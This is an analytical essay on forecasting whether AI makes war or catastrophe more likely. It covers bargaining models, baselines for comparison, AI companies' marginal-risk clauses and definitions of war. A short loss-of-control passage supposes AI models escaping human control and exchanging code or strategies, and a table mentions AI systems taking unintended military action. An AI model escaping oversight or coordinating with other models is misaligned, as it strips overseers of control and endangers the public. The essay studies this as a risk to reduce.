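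The weakest step in Gartzke's argument is the claim that an unnoticed factor can't affect a decision. People are often biased without knowing it. Gartzke excludes this by assuming that states' beliefs are right on average, but the assumption is doubtful for a first conflict with AI systems, because nobody will have had a chance to learn from earlier mistakes.

He also sets aside wars that arise because a rising state can't promise to be restrained later. He asks why fighting would make such a promise easier to believe, and suggests that these wars must continue until one side is exhausted, so states would foresee the losses and usually avoid them. He admits that he is only asserting that such wars are rare. In the two-round model, these wars can occur without uncertainty, so his argument applies to Goldstein's claims about disagreement but not to those about shifts in power.

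### From 50% to no fixed number

An event can be unpredictable in a single case and still have a known probability, as a coin toss does. Gartzke's original article contained an absolute forecast. He adapted Fearon's example, in which A and B divide $100 and each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost A $20. In Gartzke's version, B's cost is secret and equally likely to be any amount from zero to C, where C is at most $50. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Gartzke reasoned that A would demand as much as an average B would tolerate, so half of all possible Bs would refuse. Researchers could test this by collecting a large sample of crises that met all the conditions for war and checking whether about half of them became wars.

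Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected the calculation. A loses from war too, so it should moderate its demand to reduce the risk. If A demands d, B gets more by fighting whenever its cost is below d − 50, and the probability of this is (d − 50)/C. War is worth $50 − $20, or $30, to A. A's expected return is therefore

30 × (d − 50)/C + d × [1 − (d − 50)/C]

This is highest when d = 40 + C/2, which is $10 less than Gartzke had supposed. The probability of war is then

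1/2 − 10/C

The probability of war is 30% if C is $50 and 10% if C is $25. If C is $20 or less, A demands no more than $50 and there is no war. The probability stays below 50% for every value of C that Gartzke allowed.

The correction removes both the model's probability of war and the means of testing the model. If a quarter of the crises in a large sample became wars, this might confirm the model or contradict it, depending on what each side would have lost in a war and how much its government would have minded. Researchers would have to measure both, and governments have reasons to conceal how much they mind losses.

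Comparisons can also be unreliable. If A's cost is c_A instead of $20, the probability of war becomes 1/2 − c_A/(2C), so a higher cost for A makes war less likely as long as C stays the same. Economists call this comparative statics, which means changing one quantity, holding the others fixed and seeing which way the result moves. But C may change along with c_A. Suppose democracies find war more costly, at $30 instead of $20, and the governments they confront are also harder to read, so that C is $50 instead of $25. Democracies would then fight in 20% of such crises and other states in 10%, even though the higher cost on its own makes democracies more peaceful. Coletta and Gartzke conclude that "even comparative statics become problematic" when the two quantities may be related.

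### Estimating the missing quantities

Theories of conflict can give absolute probabilities as well as comparisons. If c_A is $20 and C is $50, for example, the model gives a 30% chance of war. In the two-round model, A is certain to fight if its chance of winning will fall far enough. However, these models lack measured inputs.

Some political scientists have tried to estimate the inputs from the record of past disputes. The usual tool is logit regression, which gives each factor, such as military strength, a single coefficient, so that the factor changes the probability of war in the same direction in every case. Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, objected that this ignores how states respond to each other, and derived the statistical model from a game instead.

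A small game with invented payoffs shows how the chance of war can rise and then fall as one side becomes more likely to fight back. A can challenge B or leave things as they are, and if challenged, B can fight back or give in. A's payoff is 0 if it leaves things as they are, 2 if B gives in and −4 if B fights back, which means war. A does not always choose the option with the higher expected payoff. It challenges with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the average payoff it expects from a challenge. If B fights back 10% of the time, v is 1.4, so A challenges 80% of the time and war occurs in 8% of cases. If B fights back 30% of the time, A challenges only 55% of the time, but the chance of war rises to 16.5%. If B fights back 80% of the time, A challenges about 6% of the time, and the chance of war falls to 4.6%.

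As B's resolve increases, war thus becomes more likely and then less likely. An ordinary logit regression with one coefficient for B's resolve can only represent an effect in one direction. In applications, the researcher makes the payoffs depend on measured characteristics of each state and estimates the weights that best fit what the states did. The fitted model then gives a probability of war for each dispute.

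Signorino tested both methods on artificial crises whose true causes he knew, and the logit estimates were sometimes far from the truth. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) describe some of the resulting inferences as "completely opposite" to the process that had produced the data. So even with plenty of data, an analyst could get the direction wrong. Signorino and Tarar (2006) apply the criticism to earlier tests of deterrence theory. Other researchers have since added private information, which is central to Fearon's account. *Strategic interaction and interstate crises* (2008) presents a statistical model that estimates how this information affects behaviour and allows for states learning over time.

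These methods produce the absolute probabilities that the theory alone doesn't, but those probabilities are reliable only if the game is right. When Signorino re-estimated a well-known game-theoretic model of war with his method, he found modest support for it at best, which is a reason to doubt probabilities from models that nobody has compared with data. To forecast wars between states, an analyst would also have to assume that weights fitted to disputes before AI still apply. There are no past disputes between AI systems and humanity to fit, so it is fair to say that theory can currently offer only comparative forecasts of such a war, though this is due to a lack of evidence rather than the nature of theory.

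### When AI pushes in both directions

Even a comparison needs some account of how all the relevant quantities change. AI may change several at once, as *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* suggests. In this *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak describe six possible pathways to war. The table lists them, and its last column matches each to the bargaining model.

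| Pathway | How AI would contribute | What changes in the bargaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in the balance of power | Leaders see new opportunities for aggression | A side's present chance of winning |
| Preventive war | Leaders fear that a rival will gain a large advantage | A side's future chance of winning |
| Cheaper aggression | War costs fewer lives and less equipment | The cost of war |
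| Social upheaval | Leaders use foreign aggression to deflect anger at home | Nothing, because the model treats each state as one actor |
| Accidents | AI systems take military action that nobody intended | Nothing, because nobody decides to fight |
| Distorted decisions | AI advisers give leaders wrong or aggressive advice | The gap between the two sides' estimates |

A shift in the balance of power moves the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war but doesn't narrow it, so the shift makes war more likely only if the two sides disagree about it or if more change is coming. The bargaining model doesn't cover social upheaval or accidents, so even a complete analysis of bargaining would leave out part of AI's effect on the risk of war.

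The four researchers nevertheless think these pathways are unlikely to lead directly to a major war. Leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and international institutions provide further safeguards. This is a judgment about the baseline probability of war, drawn from how states have behaved in the past rather than from the pathways. Both halves of the article's title can be right, because the probability of a major war could still be small even if AI doubled it.

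This reassurance depends largely on nuclear deterrence, which Fearon defends at length in an essay for the 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, but Fearon uses the term loosely enough to include today's systems and superintelligence. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To escape deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its opponent's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The opponent could protect its weapons from a first strike with decoys and hidden submarines, and could get around the defence by smuggling small nuclear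 devices across the border.

If Fearon is right, AI could greatly increase a state's conventional strength but add much less to its power over a nuclear rival, which would weaken the case for preventive war between nuclear powers. He does not rule out war between them. He compares their conflicts to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. The result therefore depends on how much each side cares about the issue as well as how strong it is.

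Some of the effects he discusses make war less likely, and others more likely. If AI helps both sides break into each other's military networks, neither can be sure that a complex attack will work. He says this could be "a mild force for peace". If only one side has this ability, it could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. He guesses that AI will favour defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves to better targeting. But a state that feared for its nuclear weapons would take countermeasures, which could themselves be dangerous.

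Fearon presents several of these judgments as guesses, and he explains why better ones may be hard to get even with AGI. Military forecasts usually concern events for which there are no real test data. A disarming first strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to succeed, and no state can rehearse it. For example, a strike with 1,000 independent steps would have a 37% chance of success if each step were 99.9% reliable, and a 90% chance if each were 99.99% reliable. A planner who couldn't tell these two levels of reliability apart couldn't usefully estimate the strike's chance of success. AGI might improve simulations, but Fearon thinks it would be very difficult to know whether its forecasts were better or badly misleading.

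Better prediction might still prevent wars by reducing what states can hide from one another. In the corrected version of Gartzke's example, C would shrink because A would know more about what war would cost B. If AI halved C from $50 to $25, the probability of war would fall from 30% to 10%. But AI might also lower A's own cost of war, perhaps by replacing soldiers with drones. The probability depends only on the ratio of c_A to C, so if c_A also halved, from $20 to $10, the probability would return to 30%. If c_A fell to $5, the probability would be 40%. The argument that AI reduces private information and the argument that it makes war cheaper can therefore both be sound, and AI's net effect will depend on whether C or c_A falls by a larger proportion. Governments can also respond to better prediction by becoming more secretive, in which case C might hardly fall.

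It is also unclear whether AI would make leaders' judgments more accurate. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that wars often begin when an aggressor believes a new technology will bring quick victory. Its examples include Germany's reliance on its railways in 1914 and American hopes for precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. A lead in AI could encourage the same mistake, particularly if it seemed to offer a way to eliminate the enemy's leaders at the start. This is plausible, but nearly all the examples are cases where war occurred. Without a count of the cases where a new technology made leaders confident and no war followed, the examples are only weak evidence that such confidence raises the risk of war, and they can't show by how much.

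Experts also disagree about the direction of a single effect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress towards AGI could make the world more stable, because the dangerous period is when states are unsure what their rivals have built. Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous, since competitors cut corners on safety and security to keep up. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the relationship between military AI and stability could also shift as people gain experience with the systems. A forecast that AI makes war more likely should therefore specify a period, even if it gives no probability.

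### Can directions establish importance?

Kempkey and colleagues try to reach a conclusion about the size of an effect from evidence that is mostly about its direction. Their null hypothesis is that, in an era of advanced AI, conflicts other than great-power wars are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than great-power conflict. The alternative is that these other conflicts matter at least a tenth as much. They consider whether these conflicts make great-power war more likely and whether they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI. They don't estimate the risk of great-power war itself.

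For direct escalation, they multiply four quantities: the rate of smaller conflicts, the share that draw in rival great powers, the share of those that come under pressure to escalate, and the share of those in which efforts to defuse the pressure fail. They call the product a probability, but because it includes a rate, it is closer to an expected number of great-power wars per year. If there are 60 smaller conflicts a year, rival powers join 10% of them, 5% of those come under pressure to escalate, and efforts to defuse the pressure fail 1% of the time, the product is 0.003, or about one great-power war every 333 years.

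Even if we know whether each factor rises or falls, we may not know whether their product does. The paper notes that states use proxy forces partly because they can deny involvement, which makes escalation easier to avoid. If the share of conflicts that involve rival powers doubled from 10% to 20%, but the share of those under pressure to escalate fell from 5% to 2%, the overall risk would fall by a fifth.

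The paper's main evidence for direct escalation is the Cold War, which is difficult to interpret. Dozens of proxy conflicts produced no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful management of a risk that was always high. They point out that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, and that great powers' commitments to defend allies failed to prevent escalation in 41.4% of 58 cases. These figures show that the period was dangerous, but they don't measure how often proxy wars came close to causing a superpower war.

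The effect of AI on the risk depends on how often crisis management already fails. In the invented example, pressure to escalate was common and crisis management failed only 1% of the time. The product would also be 0.003 if the pressure were ten times rarer and crisis management failed 10% of the time. If AI adds one percentage point to the failure rate, the risk doubles in the first case and rises by a tenth in the second. We can't tell the two cases apart from a record with no superpower wars, and the prediction that crisis management will deteriorate is consistent with both.

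A second model covers indirect effects, such as distrust between great powers or an arms race that begins with weapons tested in Ukraine. It multiplies the existing rate of great-power crises by the share of crises that lead to war and by an "instability effect". A value of 1 means smaller conflicts make no difference, and a value above 1 means they increase the risk. Of these three factors, the paper assesses only the instability effect, and only its direction.

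In this model, we can compare two risks without estimating either, because the crisis rate and the share of crises that lead to war appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. If the multiplier is E, smaller conflicts account for (E − 1)/E of the risk of great-power war. That share is at least a tenth if E is about 1.11 or more, whether the risk itself is 1% or 20%. The paper gives neither the great-power risk nor the size of the multiplier, and the second omission matters more here. An E of 1.01 would fit the paper's claim about direction, but smaller conflicts would then account for only about 1% of the risk.

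For terrorism and loss of control, the risk of great-power war does not cancel out of the comparison. Suppose smaller conflicts add one million expected deaths from terrorism over some period. If great-power war accounts for five million expected deaths, the contribution from terrorism is a fifth as large, well within an order of magnitude. If it accounts for 50 million, the contribution is a fiftieth. Choosing between these ratios requires an estimate of great-power risk. For loss of control, the paper does not even assign parameters, on the grounds that the result would be falsely precise.

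They conclude that the null hypothesis has poor support for great-power war and terrorism. This is fair if it means that earlier researchers assumed a large difference in importance without demonstrating it. They ask only that other researchers stop assuming a large difference and investigate further, and their conclusion does not show that the difference is small. A rough range for E would be a good start because it could settle part of the question without estimating how likely a great-power war is.

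## Choosing the baseline for a comparison

Kempkey and colleagues measure the effect of smaller conflicts against a world in which those conflicts do not affect great powers. The claim that AI makes war more likely does not, on its own, specify a baseline. Without one, the claim has no definite meaning, and two people who disagree about it may only be assuming different baselines.

### Three baselines for war

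Suppose two great powers are competing over AI, progress is rapid, and the chance of war between them in the next ten years is 3%. A forecaster could compare that 3% with how often states in similar disputes have gone to war, with the chance of war between the same rivals in a world without AI, or with the chance if AI progressed more slowly.

| Baseline | Chance of war in the baseline | Risk ratio | "War is more likely" |
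|---|---|---|---|
| States in a similar dispute | 5% | 0.6 | False |
| The same rivals without AI | 2% | 1.5 | True |
| The same rivals with slower AI progress | 4% | 0.75 | False |

These numbers could all be right at once. AI may add new causes of war to those the rivals already had. Most earlier rivals had no nuclear weapons to restrain them. Slower progress could be more dangerous than rapid progress if Sarah Kreps is right that the risk comes from the period when states are unsure what their rivals have built, because slower progress would prolong that period. If Miles Brundage is right about the dangers of speed, the figure for slower progress should be below 3%, and the claim would be true against that baseline too.

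Past disputes are the only baseline with a historical record, but the forecaster has to decide which disputes are similar. Counting only those between nuclear powers would probably give a much lower rate, based on very few cases. Goldstein uses this kind of baseline when he compares conflict between AI and humanity with conflict between human states. A world without AI would not work for this comparison, because the chance of war with AI systems there is zero and a risk ratio can't be calculated. His proposal to cap AI progress relies on a different baseline, the same conflict with faster progress. The case for the cap could therefore survive even if someone showed that states fight each other as readily as AI systems and humans would.

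A world without AI is also hard to specify. Governments would have spent their AI budgets on something else, perhaps missiles, and the forecaster has to decide what. This baseline is more useful to a historian studying whether AI contributed to a war than to a government, which can't remove AI from the world.

Slower progress is the natural baseline for policy, but the comparison depends on who slows down. In the two-round bargaining model, a declining state with an 80% chance of winning today fights if its chance will fall below 35% later. Suppose rapid progress on both sides would reduce its chance to 30%, so it fights. If both sides slow down, its chance might fall only to 55%, and it does not fight. If it slows down alone, its chance might fall to 10%, and it fights. In this example, slower AI progress makes war less likely if a treaty slows both states, but not if the declining state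 pauses alone.

### Four baselines for harm

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) set out four baselines for catastrophic harm in their October 2025 brief. An evaluator can compare a model with human performance on particular tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model.

A comparison with human performance measures ability, not risk. A model that solves more virology problems than a specialist could add a lot of risk or almost none, depending on how many would-be attackers lack a specialist. An evaluator can apply the remaining baselines to the risk itself. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic biological attack was 0.5% in 2023 and 1.2% when a company released its previous model. A competitor then released a stronger model, which raised the chance to 1.45%. If the company now releases an equally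 strong model, the chance will rise to 1.5%.

| Baseline | Annual risk in the baseline | Risk ratio after the new release | Risk difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world in 2023 | 0.5% | 3 | 1.0 |
| The company's previous model | 1.2% | 1.25 | 0.3 |
| The competitor's model | 1.45% | 1.03 | 0.05 |

The company could truthfully say that the risk has tripled since 2023, that it has risen by a quarter since the company's last model, or that the new release adds about 3%. The first two figures include the effect of the competitor's actions, so they overstate the company's own contribution. The 3% figure isolates that contribution, but it takes everything that happened earlier as given.

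Relative risk can be easier to assess, as Williams and colleagues claim, when evidence about absolute risk is scarce. In a simple model of misuse, the expected number of attacks is the number of people who attempt one multiplied by the share who succeed. Nobody knows how many people will try. But if an AI model raises the success rate from 2% to 3%, expected attacks rise by half whether 10 people try or 1,000. Trials that compare people working with and without the AI model can give some idea of the success rates. This increase can be calculated without knowing the number of attempts only if the AI model doesn't encourage more people to try. If attempts also rose by half, expected attacks would rise by 125%.

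This reasoning makes the risk ratio easier to estimate, but not the risk difference. A one-percentage-point increase in the success rate means 0.1 more successful attacks if 10 people try and 10 more if 1,000 do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore want evaluators to state increases in absolute terms. Marginal risk is a difference, so a company can't calculate it from the ratio alone.

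### How companies use marginal risk

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. This is unusual in other industries. The brief notes that an airline could hardly ask a regulator for looser rules because another airline had killed more people. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That principle takes good practice as the baseline, whereas an AI company that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones is comparing itself with bad practice.

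Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The exception was much wider in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The company promised to keep risks below acceptable levels, but it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

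Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, does not contain the clause on lowering safeguards, but the company still judges itself against competitors. It has dropped its promise to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever others do, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plan includes maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

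The rewritten policy also has rules for arguing from marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that the industry is imposing a high absolute risk, and it goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publicly explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must all approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company's regular Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk. This is better than reporting marginal risk alone, which could make a dangerous overall risk look small.

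Anthropic's remaining commitments about competitors mostly raise its standards. For example, if it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk. In the third case, which seems the most likely, some competitors can make the argument and others can't. Neither commitment then applies, and Anthropic relies on its own judgment.

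OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, 2026, when it classified its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. But the clause may not last, because OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

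Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in 2025. In February it warned that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but kept a narrower provision that allows weaker security for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of less secure, publicly available models. That provision is easier to defend than a general exception, because guarding a model against theft achieves little if a thief could download an equivalent.

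Meta's February 2025 framework defines danger by comparison. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this rule would let two companies with equally dangerous models each argue that the catastrophe could occur with the other's model, so neither model would be critical. Williams and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that better precautions at that mine alone would not have prevented the cancer, yet some courts would hold every owner liable.

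### Three steps before relaxing a safeguard

The companies' reasoning is somewhat persuasive. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that refuses to provide dangerous help may prevent very little harm if anyone can get the same help from a model without safeguards. But Williams and colleagues argue that a company must get three things right before it can rely on this reasoning.

A company making this comparison must establish that the competitor's model has passed the capability threshold. Companies find this hard even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stricter protections (ASL-3) before determining whether the model needed them. A competitor's published results may be incomplete or exaggerated, or may come from tests that aren't comparable.

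The company must also show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Competitors may keep some of their safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests a model can't see everything its developer did before release. Different techniques can protect equally well, so a model that lacks one safeguard may not be less safe.

Finally, the company must establish that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If it has an 80% chance of being right at each step, and its errors are independent, it will be right at all three steps about 51% of the time. A company under commercial pressure is also more likely to err in the direction that saves it money.

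Whether the total would rise depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, it depends on how many attackers would switch to another model. Suppose 100 people a year ask a protected model for help with a weapon and it refuses them all. If 95 of them get the same help from an unprotected competitor, the safeguard stops only five. If 50 of the 100 don't know about the competitor or can't operate it, the safeguard stops 50. An attacker may also gain by combining two models with different strengths, in which case the company's safeguards still help even if a competitor has none.

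For accidents, the number of users matters more than what a determined attacker could find elsewhere. Suppose a model without safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year, perhaps through bad medical advice, and a competitor's model with safeguards harms one in ten million. If the first has 10 million users and the second has 90 million, 19 people are harmed each year. If the second company drops its safeguards, the total rises to 100, even though its model is no more dangerous than the one already on the market.

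The argument is weakest for loss of control, because an AI system's escape from one company does not prevent an escape from another. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and releasing a second such model could double the probability of an escape. The combined risk could be higher still if the two models exchanged code or strategies.

### Small increases that add up

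A company can assess every decision correctly and still contribute to a large rise in risk. Suppose it accepts any increase of up to 10% over its last model, and ten models in a row each add the full 10%. The risk is then multiplied by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so an annual risk of 1% becomes 2.6%. In absolute terms, the first increase adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth about 0.24, although the company would report both as 10%. Williams and colleagues call the general pattern a "boiling frog" dynamic and cite a warning about "risk creep" from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The same can happen when many companies each add a little to the total.

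A fixed baseline shows how increases accumulate. After each of the first five 10% increases, the total rise from the starting point is 10%, 21%, 33%, 46% and 61%. A rule that capped the total rise at 50% would therefore block the fifth increase.

Anthropic uses something close to a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds. It asks whether a model would let a well-resourced team develop a new biological or chemical weapon that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. It gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise", so a competitor's release in 2026 doesn't change the answer. Microsoft and Amazon, in their frameworks of February 2025, instead compared their models with tools that were already available. Microsoft included open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each new open-weight release raises that baseline, so the next model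 appears to add less.

A comparison with a fixed date becomes more hypothetical every year. By 2033, evaluators will have to guess what an attacker could have done with ten-year-old AI models and modern laboratory equipment. A fixed baseline also doesn't show which company is responsible for the increase in risk.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor gives some assurance against companies repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. If every company kept it, and judged the others accurately, none would have weaker safeguards than the developer that started the process. But the least careful developer would still roughly determine how strong the others' safeguards ended up. And if companies tended to underestimate each other's safeguards, each could set its own slightly below the last company's while believing it was keeping the promise.

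Another remedy is to cap the total risk. If the risk starts at 1% a year and the cap is 2%, seven successive increases of 10% would be allowed but an eighth would not. The company seeking the eighth could reasonably object that its proportional increase was no larger than the others, so someone would need the authority to decide who gives way. A cap also requires an estimate of absolute risk, which companies had hoped to avoid by assessing marginal risk.

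Taking competitors' behaviour as given can hide how much companies could reduce risk by acting together. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and the annual risk of catastrophe is 1% if both have safeguards, 5% if only one does and 5.2% if neither does. If neither has safeguards, a company that restores its own would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, but if both restored them, the risk would fall by 4.2 points. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly because it expected its competitors to. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. Those risks may well be unavoidable for Anthropic, but a government that can regulate Anthropic and its competitors should not treat them that way.

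### Absolute risk thresholds

An absolute risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm. Regulators in other industries have used such thresholds for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators in many industries must reduce the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

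Koessler and colleagues suggest limits for AI such as a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood that cybercriminals will use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. An absolute threshold can therefore apply to marginal risk, as long as it limits the difference in risk and not the ratio. They prefer this kind of threshold for harms that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but it requires a clear baseline. They consider it unsettled whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whose.

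Risk thresholds, which limit the probability of harm, are arguably more principled than capability thresholds, which trigger safety measures when a model can do certain things. A model's capabilities are only a rough guide to how much harm will follow, because harm also depends on who has access and how well society is prepared. With risk thresholds, a company can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons and choose how to meet it. If the company commits to a limit before it estimates the risk, it also can't decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable.

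The estimates are poor because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers don't have a good understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds, and rely on the capability thresholds for most decisions.

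Setting a separate limit for each danger can also let the total risk rise as more dangers are added. American regulators used to limit the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards, including explosive debris and toxic releases, to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. If they had kept the separate limits and added seven more hazards, the permitted total would have risen to 300 in a million.

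AI companies have so far made little visible use of risk thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement let them choose between capabilities, estimated risks and other measures. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step, not because the probability of some harm had passed a limit. Anthropic (2026) describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk across its deployed models, but version 3.4 of its policy sets no probability that would be too high. It asks for strong arguments that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely, which leaves the acceptable level open. (Companies also differ on how much harm counts as catastrophic.)

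Even a rough absolute forecast can sometimes be enough to show that a risk exceeds accepted limits. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the annual probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, assuming slow AI progress. That is almost 200 in a million per year, or nearly 200 times the most lenient limit, for an event that would kill hundreds of thousands of times as many people. The comparison is imperfect because the limits apply to particular facilities or activities, while the forecast covers all AI. But even if the experts' estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still exceed the most lenient limit.

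### Matching the claim to the decision

Many decisions need much less than an absolute forecast, provided that the comparison has the right baseline.

| Decision | Claim that would support it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equally costly safeguards to adopt | Direction claim | The other safeguard |
| Whether one company's safeguard is worth its cost | Risk difference | The same model without it, with competitors unchanged |
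| Whether a rule for every company is worth its cost | Risk difference | All companies continuing as they are |
| Whether a country should slow its AI progress alone | Risk difference, if slowing is costly | The same rivals at their present speeds |
| Whether the overall risk is tolerable | Absolute forecast | None |

Different rows can give answers that seem to conflict. In the earlier example, a company's new release would raise the annual risk of a biological attack from 1.45% to 1.5%. If society would tolerate no more than 1%, both figures are too high, and the company can't bring the risk below the limit by withholding its model. The marginal forecast may then be a reasonable basis for the company's decision, but it doesn't justify a government accepting the 1.5%. A government that could make the competitor restore its safeguards too would need to know how far the risk would fall with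 both models protected, which neither company's marginal analysis would show.

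## What counts as a war

A comparison needs a definition of the outcome as well as a baseline. Two forecasters with the same baseline may disagree about whether AI makes war more likely only because one counts border clashes that kill 30 people as wars and the other requires thousands of deaths. Much of the statistical research on war takes its definitions from the Correlates of War project (COW) or the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP).

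### The Correlates of War definition

David Singer and Melvin Small began COW by trying to distinguish war from other violence. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* gives their definition as "sustained combat, involving organized armed forces" that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months, counted from the day the war starts. These deaths include armed personnel who die in combat, of their wounds or of a disease they caught in the war zone, but not civilians.

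Both sides must also be capable of "effective resistance". Sarkees (2023), in *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, explains that this separates wars from massacres and riots. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle deaths. COW classifies each war by who is fighting: states against each other, a state against an outside group, opponents within one state, or non-state groups whose fighting is not confined to one state.

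Singer and Small regarded killing as war's main characteristic, so it made sense for them to define war by deaths, but that doesn't explain why they set the threshold at 1,000 rather than 500 or 2,000. The Historical Conflict Dataset from Stockholm University uses the same threshold, as did two earlier datasets, and sharing one at least makes results easier to compare.

COW has changed several of its other rules. It used to count civilian deaths in civil wars, because historical accounts often gave only a combined total. In colonial and imperial wars it counted only the state's own dead, because nobody had reliable figures for the other side. A colonial war therefore had to be much deadlier than a war between states to be listed. In 1997 COW decided to count armed personnel on all sides in every kind of war, which, according to Sarkees, significantly increased the number of wars between states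 and outside groups. It also dropped a distinction between a state's core territory and its periphery. This moved 30 wars, including the Texan war of 1835 and the Hungarian war of 1848, from the international category to the domestic one, which makes civil war look more frequent in the new list than in the old one.

The death counts are rough too. If a source gives only total casualties, COW assumes three wounded for every death. It would therefore count 975 deaths in a conflict with 3,900 casualties and not classify it as a war. If the true ratio was 2.5 to one, about 1,114 people died and the conflict should have counted as a war.

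### The Uppsala definitions

UCDP, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, uses a much lower threshold and three separate categories. Pettersson's *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (2026) defines a state-based armed conflict as "a contested incompatibility that concerns government and/or territory", in which fighting between two parties, at least one of them a state's government, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. UCDP calls the conflict a war in any year it causes 1,000 such deaths. Pettersson's *UCDP Non-state Conflict Codebook* (2026) and *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (2026) define the other two categories.

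| Category | Who uses force | Minimum deaths in a calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| State-based conflict | A government and either another government or a named opposition organisation | 25 battle-related deaths per pair of opponents |
| Non-state conflict | Two organised armed groups, neither of them a government | 25 battle-related deaths per pair of opponents |
| One-sided violence | A government or a named group that attacks civilians | 25 civilian deaths per attacker |

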